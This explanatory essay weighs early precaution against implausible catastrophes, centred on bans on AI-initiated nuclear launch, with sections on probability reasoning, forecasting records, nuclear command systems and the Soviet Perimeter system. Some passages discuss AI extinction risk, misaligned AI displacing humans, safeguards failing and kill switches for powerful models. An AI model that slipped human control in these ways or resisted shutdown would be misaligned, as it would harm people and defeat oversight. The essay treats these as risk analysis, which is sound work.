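# Acting early against catastrophes that seem implausible: precaution, timing and AI risk

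## What it means to act before a danger exists

Precaution means taking protective action before there is firm evidence that a harm will occur. People rarely argue about precautions against familiar dangers. Even a town that has never had a serious fire pays for a fire brigade. People start to argue when the harm has no precedent, depends on missing or immature technology, and sounds like the plot of a film. One example is a machine launching nuclear weapons without a person making the decision. Should a state forbid this now, when no state says it has given a machine that power?

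Seven nuclear-armed states (China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have declared some form of support for human control over nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's factsheet *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which leaves out Israel and North Korea. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would keep artificial intelligence out of any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported. If enacted, the clause would ban a use of AI that nobody openly says they want. The House and Senate were still negotiating the final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

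### Likelihood, caution and timing

People arguing over a measure like this tend to conflate three questions: how likely the scenario is, how much caution a given likelihood deserves, and when to act.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone may put the chance of a machine launch at one in a million and still support the ban, because forbidding something that nobody plans to do gives up little. Someone else may think a launch fairly likely by 2050 but prefer to wait, because they expect engineers to know much better in ten years what kind of system to forbid. An official who expects a launch soon may still oppose the ban because they think a state at war would ignore it.

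Nuclear specialists' reactions to artificial intelligence show how easily the question of a danger's priority blurs with the question of its probability. On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, said that his colleagues, already occupied with the size of the arsenal and large modernisation programmes, asked why nuclear policy had to take up AI at all. This was a reasonable complaint about priorities, but it included no estimate of how likely a machine is to launch nuclear weapons. Vaddi himself thought the subject far from new, and mentioned the films *WarGames* and *Terminator 2* alongside Dead Hand, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation even if the leadership were dead.

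Supporters of a ban can also argue for it without saying how likely the danger is. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced her own bill against AI launch in March 2026. CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI* quotes the bill's summary, which justifies it on the grounds that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide". Someone can hold this view about caution while thinking the scenario is remote.

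A threat can be plausible without being probable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as coherence with what we know or an analogy with past events. On his account, a person may accept that a threat is plausible and still think it almost impossible that it will happen.

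### Capability, deployment and delegation

The phrase "a machine that can launch nuclear weapons by itself" can describe three situations. A capability exists when somebody has built, or could readily build, a system that can do the task. Deployment happens when an organisation installs that system where the task arises and starts to rely on it. Delegation happens when the people who hold an authority hand it to the system, so that its output takes effect with no further human decision. Here, that authority is launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons.

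The example is technically less futuristic than it sounds. Decades ago, an engineer could have built a system that launched "by itself" by wiring a seismograph to a firing circuit. But it is not obvious that any machine can yet tell a real attack from a false alarm at least as well as the officers and leaders who have to do it today.

Some automation is already deployed in nuclear systems, though it is far from controlling launches. Agahi notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) that early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches. The United States is also modernising its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, rules and links used to warn of a launch, or to decide on and order one. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, defence analysts Scharre and Depp judge that AI in nuclear operations is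 "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. They report some work on AI for NC3 cybersecurity, but the department's main AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions.

The military has terms for different degrees of delegation. A person is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise each target, and "on the loop" if the weapon acts unless a supervisor stops it. In a fully automated system, the person has no part. Moving from "in" to "on" already hands the decision to the weapon, because it will act if the supervisor says nothing or reacts too slowly.

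Prevention can aim at any of the three, and the choice matters a good deal.

A measure against the capability would stop people from building the system. This is the most thorough approach, but it usually requires giving up the most, because software that can interpret radar tracks and satellite images has many uses unrelated to nuclear launch. A measure against deployment keeps a technology out of a particular setting. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's June 2026 bill, for example, would ban AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the committee left her proposal out of its draft. The launch clause that the committee accepted is a measure against delegation. It requires the military to give up almost nothing, and in the same draft the senators urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI.

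A ban on delegating launch authority to a machine is easy to adopt, but it gives limited protection on its own. Once a capable system is in place and staff trust it, a leader could delegate authority to it with a signature. Authority can also drift to a machine while the law stays the same. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball gives two reasons. AI-enabled warfare leaves less time for judgement, and leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own. A president with a few minutes to choose from a short list of machine-written options still has legal authority over a launch, but may have little control over the decision in practice.

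Kimball therefore calls the human in the loop "necessary" but "insufficient". The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* proposes that putting the principle into practice requires, at a minimum, that decision-makers know which assessments come from AI, can challenge them, and have both the authority and the time to disregard them. Three of these conditions depend on how the military has deployed the system, and no rule about delegation can ensure them by itself. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) observes that scholars have also not settled what "meaningful human control" requires.

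### Small chances, large losses and limited time

People usually weigh an unlikely harm by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a machine launch would do $1 trillion of damage and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening over the next ten years. The expected loss is $1 trillion × 0.0001, or $100 million. A ban that halves the chance is worth $50 million. If negotiating and enforcing the ban costs $20 million, it is worth more than it costs, even though the launch would almost certainly never have happened without the ban and nobody will be able to point to anything it prevented.

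The calculation is only as reliable as the probability used in it. If the probability is one in a million, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the same ban is a waste of money. There is no record of past machine launches to show which of the two probabilities is closer to the truth. Decision theorists speak of "risk" when one can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and of "uncertainty" when one cannot do so in any precise or meaningful way. Machine launch looks much more like a case of uncertainty.

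Averages are also most useful when losses repeat. An insurer, for example, sees thousands of house fires and can recover from any one of them. Averages help less when a harm is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo it with acceptable effort or expense. A ballistic missile in flight is a very clear case. Waiting for the first accident before writing a rule can be sensible when the harm is reversible, but a rule on nuclear launches should prevent the first accident. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI*, published in South Asia Monitor, reads UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23 as also driven by worry about irreversible error. On this reading, the resolution accepts that AI may help with tasks such as verification but objects to its unchecked use where nobody can take a mistake back.

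Commitments can be irreversible too, which complicates the case for caution. A government that closes a research programme and loses its staff may be unable to rebuild it if the fear that led to the closure proves groundless.

Whether it is too early to act depends on two intervals. Lead time is the time from the decision to act until a preventive measure takes effect. Warning time is the time between the first convincing sign of a danger and the harm. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and bring into force, and the convincing sign comes two years before the harm, work on the treaty has to begin at least three years before that sign, while the evidence is still weak. If states wait for the sign, the treaty will take effect three years too late to prevent the harm.

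The American ban gives a rough idea of how long such measures take in practice. In 2023, members of both parties proposed putting the ban into law. Congress then adopted a softer statement in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, declaring it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. More than three years after the first proposal, the categorical ban was still being negotiated. Some of that delay surely reflects low priority, and Congress could move faster if it were frightened.

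Warning time is harder to guess. A near miss, or a rival's announcement that it had automated its retaliation, might give years of warning, but the first convincing sign might also be the launch order. Slow harms can also leave no time to act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by the time researchers had established the link between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

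Experiences like these motivated the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. It goes back to the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (roughly, "principle of foresight") in West German environmental policy of the 1970s, which allowed the authorities to act against pollution before scientists had proved exactly what damage it did. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This rule is fairly modest, because it removes only one excuse for delay, requires measures to be cost-effective, and leaves open which ones to take. Other versions demand much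 more. The Rio rule also concerns the environment, so applying it to weapons or software is an argument by analogy.

### The range of early actions

"Acting early" covers measures that differ enormously in cost. Roughly from cheap to costly, they are:

- Research into how the failure could come about and what would stop it. The Rome Declaration, an appeal by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts in July 2026, called for fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines its own protections against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use.
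- Monitoring. The Senate committee's draft would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in military AI. Records like these can lengthen warning time, because people notice a pattern before a disaster.
- Contingency plans, which cost little until someone needs them. Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), announced a bill that would make developers of the most powerful AI systems keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A switch of this kind helps only if people can use it faster than the harm unfolds.
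- Declarations. The European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) asked the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a joint statement in support of fail-safe measures. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, by the account of the US Treasury Secretary in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Leaders can make such a promise in an afternoon and abandon it as quickly.
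- Binding bans, by statute or treaty. These need definitions that hold up in practice and some means of enforcement, and between rival states they need a way for each side to check on the other.
- Halting development of the technology. This gives up all its other uses as well, and if rivals carry on, it may give up a military or commercial lead.

The order is only approximate. A ban on a power that nobody uses may well cost less than a good monitoring programme.

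More importantly, the probability needed to justify a measure rises steeply along the list. Suppose the loss is still the invented $1 trillion, and that $1 million of research would cut the danger by a tenth, the $20 million ban would halve it, and a halt would remove it entirely at a cost of $5 billion in forgone uses. Taken separately, the research pays for itself if the chance of a machine launch is above 1 in 100,000, the ban if it is above 1 in 25,000, and the halt only if it is above 1 in 200. If the ban is already in force, the halt can remove only the remaining half of the danger, so its threshold rises to 1 in 100.

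A person who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 can therefore consistently support the research and the ban while opposing the halt. To change her mind about the halt, an advocate would have to show that the chance or the loss is about a hundred times what she assumed, or about fifty times if the ban turns out to be worthless.

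## Why a scenario seems absurd, and what that says about its probability

Whether a measure is worth its cost depends on how likely the harm is, but many people never estimate that likelihood. They hear that a machine might launch nuclear weapons by itself, find the idea absurd and give it no further thought. Their reaction is some evidence about the probability, and how much depends on what causes it.

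### Where the impression comes from

A scenario can seem absurd because it has no precedent. No machine has ever started a nuclear war, so people have no memory to compare the scenario with. It can also seem absurd because it resembles fiction. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) uses Skynet, the military computer that launches a nuclear assault in *The Terminator*, as a thought experiment about regulators who notice a danger too late. The name alone leads many listeners to take a policy question as a joke.

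Screenwriters pick disasters for their drama, so a scenario's appearance in a film is almost no evidence that it is likely or unlikely. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* featured a program that copies itself across a computer network. In 1988 a graduate student released one by accident, and it halted about a tenth of the early internet within a day. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, no agency was watching for such an event because nobody had considered it plausible. Still, someone who can only cite a film to support a fear has not yet given any evidence for it.

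A mental shortcut underlies both sources. The entry *absurdity heuristic* on the forum LessWrong describes it as classing highly untypical situations as absurd or impossible, and calls it normally very useful for detecting nonsense. Someone who refuses to spend time on the blueprints for a perpetual motion machine is being sensible, because his sense of absurdity reflects a very well-tested law of physics and a long history of failed machines.

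Seeming absurd is evidence against a scenario to the extent that people find scenarios that never happen absurd more often than those that do. Suppose people find 90% of the scenarios that never happen absurd, and 30% of those that do happen. If a scenario seems absurd to them, we should then divide its odds by three. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would become 1 to 3,000, which is lower but doesn't rule the scenario out.

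*Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* shows how the shortcut can fail, using the example of a man who refuses to think about evolution because he knows that monkeys can't turn into humans. His experience is accurate, but it covers only a few decades, and evolution takes millions of years. The essay cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on when the heuristic becomes a bias. This can happen when a well-tested theory contradicts the impression, as when a physicist calculates that a helium balloon will rise although most objects fall. It can also happen when the question concerns the distant future, where the everyday regularities behind people's intuitions may no longer hold.

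One way to test a scenario that seems absurd is to ask which known fact would have to be false for it to happen. For perpetual motion, that fact is the conservation of energy. For a machine launch, it is hard to name one, since a crude version has been technically possible for decades. A machine launch seems absurd because people believe no government would be so foolish. That belief deserves some weight, but less than a law of physics, because governments can change their policies.

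### One story and many routes

When people find a scenario absurd, they usually have a particular story in mind. Suppose one story of a machine launch has five steps: a government installs a system to assess attacks, its staff come to rely on it, a leader gives it authority during a crisis, a faulty sensor reports missiles, and nobody intervenes in time. If each step has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and a listener would be right to call it far-fetched.

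But a government that wants to prevent a launch cares about the outcome, and other stories can end the same way. If there are twenty such stories, each independent of the rest and each with five steps that are 30% likely, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (1 − 0.00243)^20, or about 4.75%. Refuting one story lowers that chance by only about a twentieth.

Real routes are rarely independent, though. Most routes to a machine launch require that a government has installed a capable system and that its staff trust it. If all twenty routes share those two steps and differ only in the last three, the total falls to about 3.8%. If they share four steps, it falls to about 0.8%, and adding routes can't raise it above 0.81%, the chance that all four shared steps happen. An advocate can also inflate the total by splitting one route into several that hardly differ. Shared steps make prevention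 easier, because a measure that blocks one of them blocks every route that needs it.

Vivid detail can push people's estimates too high. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, although an invasion followed by a suspension cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to picture. A detailed scenario can therefore lead believers to overestimate its probability, and it can also lead sceptics who reject the story to dismiss the whole danger.

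Multiplying single figures also hides how unsure people are of each one. Suppose each of the five steps is equally likely to have a true chance of 10% or 50%, which averages 30%. The average for the whole story is still 0.24%, but the true figure is lower in 26 of the 32 possible combinations. A few bad combinations, the worst of which gives 3.1%, pull up the average. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, applied this kind of reasoning to the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. His best estimate was about 1.6%, but he warned that "means are misleading" when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. An expected-value calculation does need the mean, but someone who accepts that calculation can also think, perhaps correctly, that the true risk is probably much smaller.

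### When the safety argument may be wrong

Sometimes experts answer a fear with a calculation that puts the risk at almost nothing. How far should it reassure people? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs" and A for "the safety argument is sound". The probability that matters is then

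P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and thinks that even then the chance of catastrophe would be one in a thousand. The first term is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

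The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was flawed when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because the physics of his day did not include radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had adequate physics but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

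Their main application is to particle colliders. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the planet into more of the same. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to bound.

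In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to notice if it had been destroyed. They repaired the argument and lowered the upper bound on the risk to less than one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, would have to be for the risk to be tolerable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume so without a substantive argument. They concluded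 that the safety report should not be the final word. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists behind the black-hole analysis, spoke of a probability below 10^-40. On its own, such a figure is no more reassuring than a far larger one, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is so much greater.

The method's weak point is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence but does not make the feared event likely, as the repaired strangelet analysis illustrates. If the reader in the earlier example put the risk given a flaw at one in a million, the total would be two in a billion and the correction would hardly matter. People using the formula therefore still have to judge how likely the event is on general background knowledge alone. Ord and colleagues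 accept that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they see no plausible way it could, and think that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal.

A second, independent safety argument makes the case for safety much stronger, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the catastrophe to happen. The CERN analysis, for example, argued that any black holes would evaporate, and that even if they did not, dense stars would not have survived the same process for as long as they have.

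The correction also lowers very high estimates. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. Suppose a reader thinks this outcome is 99% likely if their argument is sound and 5% likely if it is flawed, and she sees a 40% chance that it is flawed. Her overall estimate should be about 61%.

### Dismissed warnings and failed ones

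Many confident dismissals have turned out to be wrong. In the late 18th century, members of the French Academy of Sciences denied that stones fall from the sky. They changed their minds after the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot investigated a shower of stones at L'Aigle in 1803. The GW Regulatory Studies Center retells this story as a warning to regulators. The members' doubts had been reasonable in one respect, since astronomers did not discover the first asteroid until 1801 and nobody knew where such stones could come from.

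In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that expecting power from transforming atoms was "moonshine". He was right about the reactions he knew, which used more energy than they released. Within days Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction, and five years later chemists in Berlin found a reaction that could sustain one. In the formula's terms, Rutherford had good reason to assign a low P(X|A), but A was false.

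Confident warnings have also been wrong. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer. The colliders have run for years without harming anyone.

Neither list gives an error rate. People remember Rutherford's remark because it was wrong, and forget the many dismissals that were right. Forgotten predictions of doom are just as hard to count. Estimating a rate fairly would require a reference class, which is a set of comparable cases. Somebody would have to write down the scenarios before knowing how they ended, include the dull ones, and record which disasters people prevented. No such list exists for unprecedented technological catastrophes.

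Choosing the reference class is difficult even for a well-defined event. No machine has launched a nuclear weapon on its own in the more than 80 years since 1945. If each year counts as an independent trial, 80 years without an event is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of up to about 3.7% a year. But for most of those years no machine could launch anything, so they hardly count as trials. One could instead look at false alarms in early-warning systems, or at how often armed forces have automated a task they once reserved for people. Each choice would give a different answer, and choosing between them depends on judging which similarities matter.

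### Whether such probabilities can guide policy

The dispute over human extinction from AI faces the same difficulty. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. That week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

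If nobody knows how to estimate it, should governments use the number at all? The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, say no. Part of their case is that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a bare number is not one. They see three ways to support a probability:

- **From past frequencies.** Insurers can do this for car accidents, but there is no suitable reference class for AI extinction. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that a trend line through deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low figure, which would describe current systems and not the future ones that people fear.
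- **From a theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and governance.
- **From judgement.** Here the forecaster asks for trust. In a months-long tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predicting events, said 0.38%.

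They argue that a good record on ordinary questions cannot settle whom to trust. If one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and a second is just as accurate except that they never give a probability below 1%, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

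The legal scholar Tokson replied in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Lawfare, 2024) that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, including pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks a rule against limiting freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject would strike down much existing law. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials either, but somebody had to decide whether to launch, and "doing nothing" was one of the options.

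Tokson also denies that the estimates are baseless. A forecaster can split extinction into three steps: people develop AI more capable than themselves, they fail to align it with human interests, and it displaces them as the less capable species. The forecaster can then use precedents to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. This makes the reasoning easier to criticise, but the reference-class problem remains. For instance, invasive species have wiped out native ones, but most introduced species wipe out none, and it is unclear how relevant either fact is to AI.

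The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tokson shows that uncertainty does not justify ignoring a danger, but that does not make 10% a good estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk. That is also a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event, so it needs the same kind of support that they demand from others.

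One improvement would be to stop asking experts for a single number. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe from the strength of the evidence against one, and treats the remainder as ignorance. An expert who says 25% may have evidence worth 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. Another who says 25% may have 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 unknown. The ratio is one to three in both cases, but the second expert knows almost nothing. An official might respond to the first estimate with a safeguard and to the second with research.

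Forecasts also concern very different events. Hubinger's forecast was about extinction. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that experts in an MIT study judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to prove catastrophic by 2030, but their definition of catastrophe included any loss above $100 billion.

The best evidence on how well forecasters performed comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by then. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the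 air, so they did not underrate new technology in general.

The pattern continued with the institute's later panel of AI experts. In a survey in late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score on a hard programming benchmark of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a reader's comment there, the benchmark had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved. In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would complete four times out of five by the end of the year, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The median prediction was 3.4 hours. By 8 May the best measured figure was already 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their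 AI Timelines* (2026), also from the institute.

These results are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a capability as absurdly far off, but they do not show that forecasts of catastrophe are accurate, or even too low. Benchmarks measure what a system can do, while a catastrophe also requires that the system is misused or misaligned and that safeguards fail. The results do not test forecasts about those steps. One also cannot simply trust the most accurate forecasters, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation across the tournament's participants between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk.

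Faster progress could still raise a careful person's estimate indirectly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. If those are the only two possibilities, someone who raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 50% should raise her overall estimate from 3.6% to 6%. The test results support the move from 20% to 50%, but the 2% and 10% are judgements that nobody has been able to check.

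Even rough estimates can be enough to decide on cheap measures. Suppose a safeguard is worth having if the risk of extinction is above 0.01%, and a costly restriction only if it is above 1%. In 2022, the median superforecaster put the risk at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Both estimates would justify the safeguard, but only the expert's would justify the restriction. An official choosing between the two estimates would have no relevant track record to go by.

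## How nuclear launch could come to be automated

The five-step story of a machine launch in the previous section gave every step the same invented chance of 30%, but some steps are already close to existing practice and others are remote. Telling them apart requires following a launch order through NC3, from the first warning to the missile.

### From sensor to missile

The American nuclear command system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, many of which the Pentagon is replacing. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025), these systems must ensure that an authorised order gets through and prevent any launch without one. These aims conflict because removing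 checks speeds up mistaken orders as well as real ones.

Detection comes first. Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile some minutes later. Computers filter the readings, since no person could watch them all. Schneider (2026) writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that new sensors have made launch warning "a big data challenge". Machine learning is therefore an obvious tool for the task. A program might learn to tell a missile from a forest fire or a sunlit cloud.

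Software then works out where the missile is heading, but officers assess whether the attack is real. They want evidence from both satellites and radars, because the two work on different physical principles and are unlikely to fail in the same way at once. AI could add photographs and intercepted messages to this evidence.

Senior officers then advise the president in a conference call, using options that planners have prepared. An AI tool could rank these options or predict the enemy's reply. The president would have little chance of spotting a mistake, because he would see a summary and not the data.

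The decision to launch American nuclear weapons belongs to the president alone, and no part of it is automated. In The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal*, Air Force and Space Force officers insist that a machine alone will never be able to decide to use nuclear weapons. They want people "in or at least on the loop". Having people only on the loop is harmless for scheduling maintenance, but for a launch it would leave them with only a veto.

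After the decision, a command centre transmits a short coded order over several independent routes. Machines already do most of this work, and the officers hope that AI can help orders arrive quickly and securely. Crews then check the message against codes in their safes, and at least two people act together to launch the missiles. Once launched, the missiles guide themselves and nobody can call them back.

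Automation has been part of nuclear operations for decades, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) forecasts that use of newer machine-learning programs will grow. Public accounts mostly describe what officers hope AI will do, with much less about what anyone has installed, especially in Russia and China.

### Minutes to decide

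One reason to automate the launch decision itself is speed. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) estimate that a missile would take about 30 minutes if launched from land and 15 if launched from a submarine. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes between launch and impact. Detecting the attack, assessing it, advising the decision-maker and transmitting the order would also have to fit into that time.

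The other reason for automating launch is the fear of a strike that kills the leadership. If everyone with launch authority dies in the first minutes, nobody may be able to order a launch in response. A rival who expects this has a reason to attack first.

Governments have mostly relied on people to address this fear. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. British prime ministers handwrite letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A machine that retaliates by itself is another way to address the same fear.

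A government that builds a machine to launch nuclear weapons automatically is also taking a precaution against an unlikely catastrophe, a surprise attack. It cannot wait for firm evidence, because that evidence would be the attack itself. A general preference for precaution therefore cannot settle whether to build the machine or ban it. That decision requires comparing the risk of a successful surprise attack with the risk of a mistaken launch.

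Suppose the chance of an attack on the leadership is 1 in 10,000 a year, and a machine that retaliates automatically would halve it by deterring the attacker. If a mistaken launch would be as bad as the attack, the machine makes the country safer only if its chance of launching by mistake is below 1 in 20,000 a year. If a serious false alarm occurs once every five years, the machine has to reject more than 3,999 of every 4,000 false alarms.

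To show with 95% confidence that an automated launch system would mistake fewer than about 1 in 4,000 false alarms for a real attack, engineers would have to test it on about 12,000 realistic false alarms without a single error. Far fewer serious false alarms have ever occurred, and simulated ones contain only the faults their designers thought of.

The machine can reject a smaller share of false alarms if it is switched on only in a crisis. If it is on 1% of the time and false alarms are no more common during crises, it has to reject only about 39 of every 40. The Soviet Union designed its own system to be used in roughly this way.

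### Perimeter

In the 1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, which Western writers usually call Dead Hand. The journalist David Hoffman described it in a 2009 book based partly on interviews with people who had worked on it. In his account, the military leadership would activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and shaking ground. If the sensors found these signs and the communication links to the leadership had failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker would decide whether to launch. They could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

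People in a position to know disagree about how automatic the system was. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, told an American interviewer in 1992 that the sensors could trigger a launch with no person involved. Others said that Soviet leaders had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, and Hoffman accepts their account. Lowther and McGiffin quote Hoffman's description of the system as "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order, so by his account a launch still required a human decision.

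The officers in the bunker may have been a weak check. They would have known only that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow did not answer, with no way to find out more. But Perimeter required both signals, and a false report of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory combined with silence from the capital is much less likely than a false radar track.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, defended it as a safeguard against haste. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel that he must launch now or lose the chance. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. This is a good argument, and it holds even though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The system could deter an attack only if the enemy knew about it.

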